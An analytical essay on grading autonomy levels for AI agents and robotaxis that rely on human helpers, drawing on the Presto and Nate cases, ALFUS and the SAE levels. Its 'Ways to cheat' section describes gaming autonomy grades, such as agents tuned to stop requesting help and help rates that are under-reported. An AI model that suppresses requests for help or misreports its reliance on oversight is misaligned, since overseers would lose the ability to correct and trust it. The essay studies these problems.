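"At least one" could mean a single hint or a dozen corrections. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, although OpenAI concludes that its agents still require "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. The figure also leaves out failures. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, fewer than 30% of all attempts would have succeeded without a person's help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded tasks with uncertain ones.

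OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. This ratio is a poor guide to fan-out because the researchers do plenty besides supervising agents, and because it measures how much agent time they use, which may be well below what one person could manage.

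### Presto and Nate

In two cases, American authorities took action over companies' claims about how little human help their software used. One concerns Presto Automation, which sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, Presto settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, describes the settlement as non-monetary.

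Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), that rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff. It left out contractors in places such as the Philippines and India, who read the customer's words on a screen and entered the order. The contractors entered every order in the first version that used Presto's own speech technology, launched in September 2022, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023.

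At least 95% of orders needed no human intervention by one definition, but all of them involved it by another. Theoversight figures differ only because of whose work Presto counted. The refund shop could do the same by sending its unusual claims to an outside contractor and reporting that its own clerks had handled none of them.

In October 2022 one Presto executive advised against using "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another complained that the company was reporting high accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration by the SEC's description, because the software did turn speech into text and read the order back. But a customer who heard that Presto had eliminated human order taking would hardly have guessed that a person was typing in her order.

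The other case was still a set of allegations in April 2025, when the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced the indictment of Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Nate's app promised to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors that AI did this without people except in "edge cases", while the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". They say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, with some simple bots added in late 2021. Saniger is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

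"Edge cases" reasonably describes what a clerk handles for the refund agent or a remote helper handles for a robotaxi, so the phrase could reassure an investor. But an investor would have needed the help rate to know whether it was true of Nate. Nate had a dashboard with its automation rate, and prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it and told people the data was a trade secret. The robotaxi companies give a similar reason for withholding their own rates. Withholding them isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since the companies openly employ remote helpers and Saniger allegedly concealed his. Still, the Nate case helps explain why a senator might not want to take the companies' word for how much help their cars need.

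According to the indictment, as PhilSTAR Life quotes it, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left Nate with fewer helpers and a backlog of purchases, and Saniger allegedly had an employee set up another call centre in Romania. If the allegations are true, Nate's app could have completed almost nothing without its contractors, whereas Waymo's cars still crossed thousands of dark traffic signals in San Francisco on the day its helpers fell behind.

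## Rules for grading an agent that needs help

People in the Philippines have helped both Presto's order-taking system and Waymo's robotaxis, but hardly anyone would give the two the same grade. It is harder to state the rule that separates them. Engineers, critics and officials hold or imply at least five:

1. **The safe-state rule:** help leaves the level alone if the machine can reach a safe state unaided.
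2. **The no-help rule:** any help that the machine needs to finish its task lowers the level.
3. **The label rule:** the assessor reports the level together with the kind of help, the help rate and the time allowed for an answer.
4. **The one-service rule:** the assessor grades the machine and its helpers together.
5. **The description rule:** the assessor drops levels and describes each party's role and the system's limits.

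### Safe stops or no help at all

SAE International uses the safe-state rule to separate Level 3 from Level 4. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, at Level 3 you may have to drive "in order to maintain safety", and at Level 4 only "in order to reach your destination". The rule identifies dependence on human help that can injure someone. A company can also test for this dependence before launch by cutting the connection and watching what the car does, and the result doesn't depend on who is on shift.

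Changing Lanes likens Waymo's helpers to air traffic controllers, who guide pilots without touching the controls. The comparison only partly supports the rule, because although controllers don't fly the plane, judging the safety of air travel still requires knowing how good they are.

The no-help rule relies on the literal meaning of "autonomous." eVTOL News, an aviation publication, argues that the adjective is binary, so for any given task a person or system either acts autonomously or has supervision. The Drive's *The Language of Self-Driving Cars Is Dangerous* made the same argument about cars. Lassiter and Bent also lean this way, describing autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is less strict and objects mainly to *frequent* help. All of them can point out that a car that stops safely and waits has still not done what its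 passenger paid for.

However, the no-help rule would rank a washing machine above every robotaxi that has ever asked for help. A washing machine, an example mentioned in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), needs no human interaction during a wash cycle, but nobody regards it as highly autonomous.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for more than 25 years, would lower the level only while the help lasts. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it asks for remote assistance, and then as Level 4 again. The standard lets the level change during a trip. The school bus in Austin gives his suggestion some support, because the car relied on a person to recognise active signals, which is part of watching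 the road. But a Level 2 driver watches continuously and can brake, while the agent in Michigan could only answer a question. Calling the car Level 2 would imply that she had far more control than she did.

### ALFUS and the label rule

Huang, Messina and Albus worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that brought together military laboratories, contractors and researchers in 17 workshops from 2003. The group wanted standard terms and measures for robots that work without a person on board. It began with levels of autonomy and came to think that the levels were too narrow, for the reason that the washing machine illustrates. Its framework therefore has three axes:

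- **Mission complexity** covers matters such as time limits, the number of decisions and how much the machine has to know.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles and how fast the surroundings change.
- **Human independence** is the level of autonomy proper, and the other two axes give it context.

Huang and colleagues list several measures of a machine's independence from humans. These include the share of mission time during which people intervene and the share of the plan people prepared beforehand. They also rank the decisions people make, from assigning the whole mission, through setting goals and choosing a route, down to controlling the motors directly. A machine scores better if it can identify the right person to ask and negotiate with her than if it waits for an operator to decide what to communicate. The last measure is the operator's workload.

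They also drafted a summary scale from 0 to 10, which combines some of these measures.

| Reference level | What people do | Share of time they interact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hardly anything | Approaching zero |
| 7 | Provide strategic goals | 6–35% |
| 4 | Approve decisions and provide tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 1 | Decide, and provide waypoints | 66–95% |
| 0 | Control the machine remotely | Not stated |

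A robotaxi that gets help for 0.6% of its working time scores close to 10 on that measure, but if the help consists of waypoints between traffic cones, it scores 1 in the middle column. The draft assumes that people who make detailed decisions spend most of the mission making them, but a remote helper makes one and moves on to another car.

The best argument for the label rule is that the amount of help and the kind of help can put an agent at opposite ends of the same scale, so anyone who gives a single score has to ignore one or average the two. Huang and colleagues thought that a single index for all three of their axes was probably oversimplified. In their examples, a machine that scores 2 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 8 for independence has the same total, 15, as one that scores 7, 2 and 6, although the first does a simple job nearly alone and the second does a complex job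 in easy surroundings. Where one ability depends on another, they suggest using the lower score instead of the average, because good tactics are of little use to a robot that can't see.

Their measures don't include the time allowed for an answer. They come closest when they mention "neglect tolerance", a robotics term for how well a robot copes while its operator attends to something else. The label rule needs to include this time because 4% of refund claims can wait in a queue for days, while a car that needs help 4% of the time may be stopped in a junction.

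ALFUS was also far from finished in 2007. The group had not agreed how to weight its measures, so the only weights in use were zero and one. It also hadn't settled how to measure workload, and was considering whether to count screens, mouse clicks or the time an operator could look away. Anyone who adopts the label rule today faces some of these problems, although counting a clerk's minutes in a refund shop is easier than rating a battlefield for an army.

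### Grading the whole service

A passenger depends on both the car and its helpers. In the slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) argues that robotaxi companies will keep needing helpers, and that the question is whether the car and its helpers together are acceptably safe. The slides use the example of the Austin bus, where one wrong word set a stopped car moving. An assessor who tested only the car, or only the agent, could have missed this problem.

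Hsu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to teams of software agents, which they would test as a whole. One agent may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so the team can move money although no single agent could. The same test seems right for a team that includes a human clerk.

ALFUS draws the system boundary just as widely. Operator stations and crewed support vehicles count as parts of an "unmanned system" if the robot needs them to reach its goals, even if they do most of the processing. But Huang and colleagues define autonomy as the system's "own ability", independent of human interaction, so they include the helper in the system while measuring autonomy by how much the machine does without her.

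The one-service rule leaves out that last step, so it can't produce a level of autonomy. An ordinary taxi company also gets its passengers across town without their help, so under this rule the company and its drivers would be as autonomous as Waymo. The rule is more useful as a guide to testing whether the machine and its real helpers, with their real delays and mistakes, produce a good enough result.

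### Doing without levels

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argue that the driving levels now benefit developers far more than the public. The two social researchers spent three years working with and interviewing the people who build these vehicles. In their view, numbering the levels suggests that automation advances in a straight line, that it simply replaces human work and that more is better. The 2018 edition of the standard described the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that a higher number is not a higher rank, but Stayton and Stilgoe point out that people read the numbers as a ranking.

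Stayton and Stilgoe's best example is a pair of vehicles that both count as Level 4. Waymo's minivans drove on public roads in Arizona, while slow shuttles at Heathrow Airport ran on dedicated infrastructure away from other traffic. A town council deciding whether to allow either one would learn almost nothing it wanted to know from the shared level. Stayton and Stilgoe would instead describe the conditions in which a system works, including the place, the infrastructure, the road rules and anything else it depends on. Remote helpers would surely belong on that list.

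Critics of autonomy levels acknowledge that railways use four grades of automation without much trouble, because a railway closes its tracks to everyone else. That weakens the case for dropping levels everywhere. A refund agent's surroundings are more like a railway than a city street, with a fixed set of records and a short list of permitted actions, so a buyer could learn more from a refund agent's level than from a robotaxi's.

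*Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user* (Koopman, 2021) bases its modes on the responsibilities of the person in the car. It presents them as a complement to the driving levels, which Koopman thinks engineers should keep. EE Times' *We Really Need to Talk About Mode Confusion* (2022) describes the modes as a replacement for the levels and lists four: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. The modes divide responsibility into driving, driving safety and other safety matters.

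The testing mode avoids a dispute over which level a car under test belongs to. Stayton and Stilgoe observe that companies test "Level 4" cars with a safety driver who is ready to take over, which on their reading makes the cars Level 3 at most. SAE International grades the intended design, so a company can reply that the car is a Level 4 design under test. With a separate testing mode, nobody has to settle that question, and it is clear that somebody has to watch the road. The modes are less useful for remote help, because a passenger's responsibilities are the same whether or not someone in an office picks the path. Koopman has since drawn up a separate taxonomy of remote roles.

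### Six cases

The table applies all five rules to the same six cases. The robotaxis can stop by themselves. The refund agent leaves a claim unpaid until the clerk decides on it. The coding agent works on its own copy of the software, so nothing breaks if it pauses. In the last case, the shop has replaced the clerk with a second AI model.

| Case | Safe-state rule | No-help rule | Label rule adds | One-service rule tests | Description rule records |
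|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi whose helper chooses between two paths | Level stays | Level drops | A choice, requests per mile, seconds | Whether car and helper take the right path | The car drives, the helper chooses |
| Robotaxi waiting for a path in a live lane | Stays only if the stop counts as safe | Drops | A new path, requests per mile, how long the car can block the lane | Whether helpers answer before anyone comes to harm | The car stops itself, the helper frees it |
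| Robotaxi that a person drives remotely at up to 10 mph after a safe stop | Stays | Drops | Control, how often, how long the car can stand there | Whether the operator and the connection are safe at that speed | A person drives, within stated limits |
| Refund agent that holds odd claims | Stays | Drops | A decision, 4 claims in 100, ten days | Whether customers get the right refund in time | The agent pays ordinary claims, the clerk decides the rest |
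| Coding agent that asks one question in a day's work | Stays | Drops | A fact, once a day, until evening | Whether the finished software works | The agent writes, a developer answers and accepts the work |
| Refund agent whose helper is another AI model | Stays | Drops, unless only human help counts | A model's decision, 4 claims in 100, seconds | Whether both models make the same mistake | Two models decide, the shop answers for both |

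The safe-state rule leaves nearly every level unchanged and the no-help rule lowers nearly every one, so neither helps much in telling the six apart.

The safe-state rule gives an unclear result only for the car stopped in a live lane. Stopping may have lowered the car's own risk of a crash, but it may be blocking an ambulance. Axios reported that after a Waymo car got stuck in Austin in 2026, safety advocates worried about how such vehicles cope with emergencies. Koopman told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" new situations and that machine learning is at its worst in them. The label rule handles this case better because the company would have to write down how long its car can block a lane. The fire brigade would object to a limit of ten minutes, and a limit of twenty seconds would commit the company to having enough helpers to meet it.

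The disagreement over remote driving is partly about time. Bogdoll and colleagues lower the level for as long as a person drives, while the safe-state rule grades the design. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty. They distinguished a machine's nominal level from its level at a given instant, but didn't settle how to use the two. The description rule avoids this difficulty by stating that a person is driving, at no more than 10 mph, after a stop.

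An autonomy label has to record what the human's answers decide as well as how often the agent asks. Suppose a coding agent asks one question during an eight-hour run, and the developer spends two minutes on it. Although that is only 0.4% of the time, Feng and colleagues would still keep the agent out of their top level, where the user only observes. It seems harsh to put this agent in the same class as one that asks fifty questions. But if it asked which of two databases it may delete, the answer could matter more than the rest of the day's work, and counting questions or minutes would not show that.

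If a second model replaces the clerk, the rules unexpectedly give different results. ALFUS measures *human* independence, so the refund agent's score would rise to the top of the scale. The no-help rule, read literally, would leave the agent's level unchanged, because the agent needs exactly as much help as before. Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be another AI, but they mean whoever makes the request, and neither the clerk nor the second model does that.

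The customer's risk depends more on whether the helper makes different mistakes from the agent than on whether the helper is a human or a model. A clerk may be slow and tired, but she might notice a forged receipt that fooled the agent. A second model from the same developer could well accept it for the same reason the agent did. Hsu and colleagues would have the shop record what the second model may do for the agent being assessed, which at least lets a buyer see that no human is involved.

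Feng and colleagues define an agent as a system that includes one or more models, so the shop could also hide the second model by presenting the pair as one agent that never asks for help. An assessor could prevent this by including everything that takes part in the decision in the assessment, then counting human and machine help separately.

### Ways to cheat

A company could get around the safe-state rule by calling any halt "safe", even a stop in the middle of a junction, as Bryant Walker Smith foresaw in his objection to the driving standard. The remedy is to state beforehand where the machine may stop and for how long, and to test it with nobody answering its requests for help. A company could also call control "advice". If a helper guided the car to the kerb through a series of small "suggestions", the company could claim that the car reached safety unaided. Koopman writes in *All Robotaxis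 Have Remote Drivers* that remote staff are "drivers in a practical sense", whatever companies call them. That goes too far for a helper who answers one question about a stationary car, but it is a fair description of someone who has to watch the road while the car moves.

The no-help rule has a worse weakness, because the easiest way to improve an agent's grade is to have it stop asking for help. In the example of a thousand refund claims, the agent that never asked cost the shop far more than the one that flagged most of the odd claims, yet it gets the better grade. A company could also improve the grade by defining help more narrowly, as Presto did when it left its contractors out of the count, or by narrowing the task to exclude the odd cases.

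A label offers more places to hide things, simply because it has more fields. The shop could choose the flattering measure, publish a yearly average that buries one terrible week, or write "advice" in the field for the kind of help. Three requirements would make this harder:

- The label names the most control that a helper *can* take, even if she has never used it. Waymo would have to list its 2 mph prompt.
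- It includes the worst day as well as the average.
- The figures come from logs and settings instead of job titles. If a company's policy allows an agent only to read data but its password also lets it write, Hsu and colleagues would record the conflict openly.

The one-service rule lets a company use a large staff to hide a weak machine. Presto's restaurants, for example, may well have received accurate orders. A company could also pass its test with many helpers on duty and then dismiss half of them. The grade would have to include a minimum staffing level and lapse if the company went below it.

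Stayton and Stilgoe complain that developers exploit the levels, but developers could exploit descriptions just as easily. A company that writes its own description can be vague about important points and add a sentence making the customer responsible for everything. Two such descriptions would also be hard to compare. A regulator could require a standard form with fixed questions and measured answers, but that form would closely resemble a label without a number.

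### Which rule for which purpose

Liability depends on who had a duty and who failed in it, and neither can be determined from an autonomy level. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, calls it "really problematic" that companies wrote to Senator Markey as though the computer alone were responsible for safety. Waymo describes its remote assistance as "advice, not control", which may be accurate about who steers, but an adviser can also be careless. A description of roles and a log of who did what would be more useful to a court than a level. When one company owns the car and employs the helper, the injured person may hardly care whether the mistake was the car's or the helper's. The distinction matters much more if the helper works for a contractor, or if the shop bought its refund agent from one company and the second model from another.

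A regulator who approves a system for public use has to know what happens when nobody answers a request for help and when somebody answers wrongly. The safe-state rule covers the first case, but the second requires a test of the whole service. The Austin car shows why one test can't replace the other, since it would presumably have kept waiting if no reply had come. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission demands and what the system can do. For a fleet with remote helpers, that gap can grow quickly if demand for help rises and the number of helpers doesn't, so an approval could sensibly limit the number of cars per helper.

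Labour forecasts require an estimate of the hours of human work that will remain. Suppose clerks spend six minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month, or 1,000 hours altogether. If an agent takes over everything except the 4% that are odd, 40 hours remain, or somewhat more if odd claims take longer. Without the help rate, a forecaster could make the serious mistake of concluding that no clerks are necessary because the agent can reach a safe state by itself, or that their jobs are secure because it needs help.

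The no-help rule is most appealing for public claims, because it is close to what people take those claims to mean. To avoid misleading anyone, a company could keep the word "autonomous" for systems that never need a person. But very few systems would qualify, and companies would still need a word for the others. Koopman (2021), in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, asks that any explanation for consumers be "readily apparent from a single picture". The driving levels fail that test, and so would a label with a dozen fields. Passengers mostly need to know whether they have to do anything and whether a person may be advising the car. Two short sentences can cover that, as long as the full label is available to anyone who wants to check them.

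### A label for the refund agent

Under the label rule, the shop might publish something like this for one month. **Every figure is invented.** The level uses the T4 tier that Hsu and colleagues propose, with the clearer wording that allows an agent to ask for help once it is waiting safely.

| Field | Entry (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Level | T4 for up to ten days after a request |
| Task and setting | Refunds of up to £200 on domestic orders; 10,000 claims, of which 400 were odd |
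| Kind of help | A clerk decides the claim, and the agent can't overrule her |
| Most control a helper can take | The clerk can pay a refund herself in the payment system |
| Who helps | Three people, two of whom work for a contractor; no AI helpers |
| Help rate | 430 requests, or 4.3% of claims: 380 odd ones and 50 ordinary ones |
| Help the agent should have requested | About 20 odd claims, estimated from a sample that a manager checked afterwards |
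| Helper time | Six minutes a request, or 43 hours in the month |
| Time allowed for an answer | Ten days |
| Time taken | Half within three hours, 95% within two days, three claims after more than ten days |
| If nobody answers | The money stays where it is and the claim stays open |
| Quality of help | The clerks decided 18 of 20 planted claims correctly |
| Worst day | 90 claims waiting, after a courier's records system failed |
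| What voids the label | A new model, a higher refund limit, wider access to payments, or fewer than two clerks on duty |

Customers would see a shorter version: "Most refunds are automatic. A person decides about 4 claims in 100, usually within two days."

Even three late claims matter, because the shop has said that waiting is harmless for ten days, so its T4 claim was false for those customers. The shop could extend the limit, hire another clerk in busy weeks or have the agent pay small claims on the tenth day. It would be dishonest to leave the entry unchanged and keep advertising T4 without qualification.

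The contractor's staff appear in the same row as the shop's own clerk, which rules out Presto's way of counting. If the shop later replaced all three people with a second AI model, the help rate would stay at 4.3%, but the helpers row would change and the 43 hours would fall to nearly zero, so both a labour economist and a worried customer could see what had happened.

The label also lets the shop compare two sources of error. The agent failed to ask about roughly 20 of the odd claims. The clerks got 2 of the 20 planted claims wrong, and at that rate they would have wrongly decided about 38 of the 380 odd claims they received. With only 20 tests, their true error rate could easily be 3% or 25%. But on these figures, the shop would probably gain more by finding out why its clerks make mistakes than by buying an agent that asks more often.
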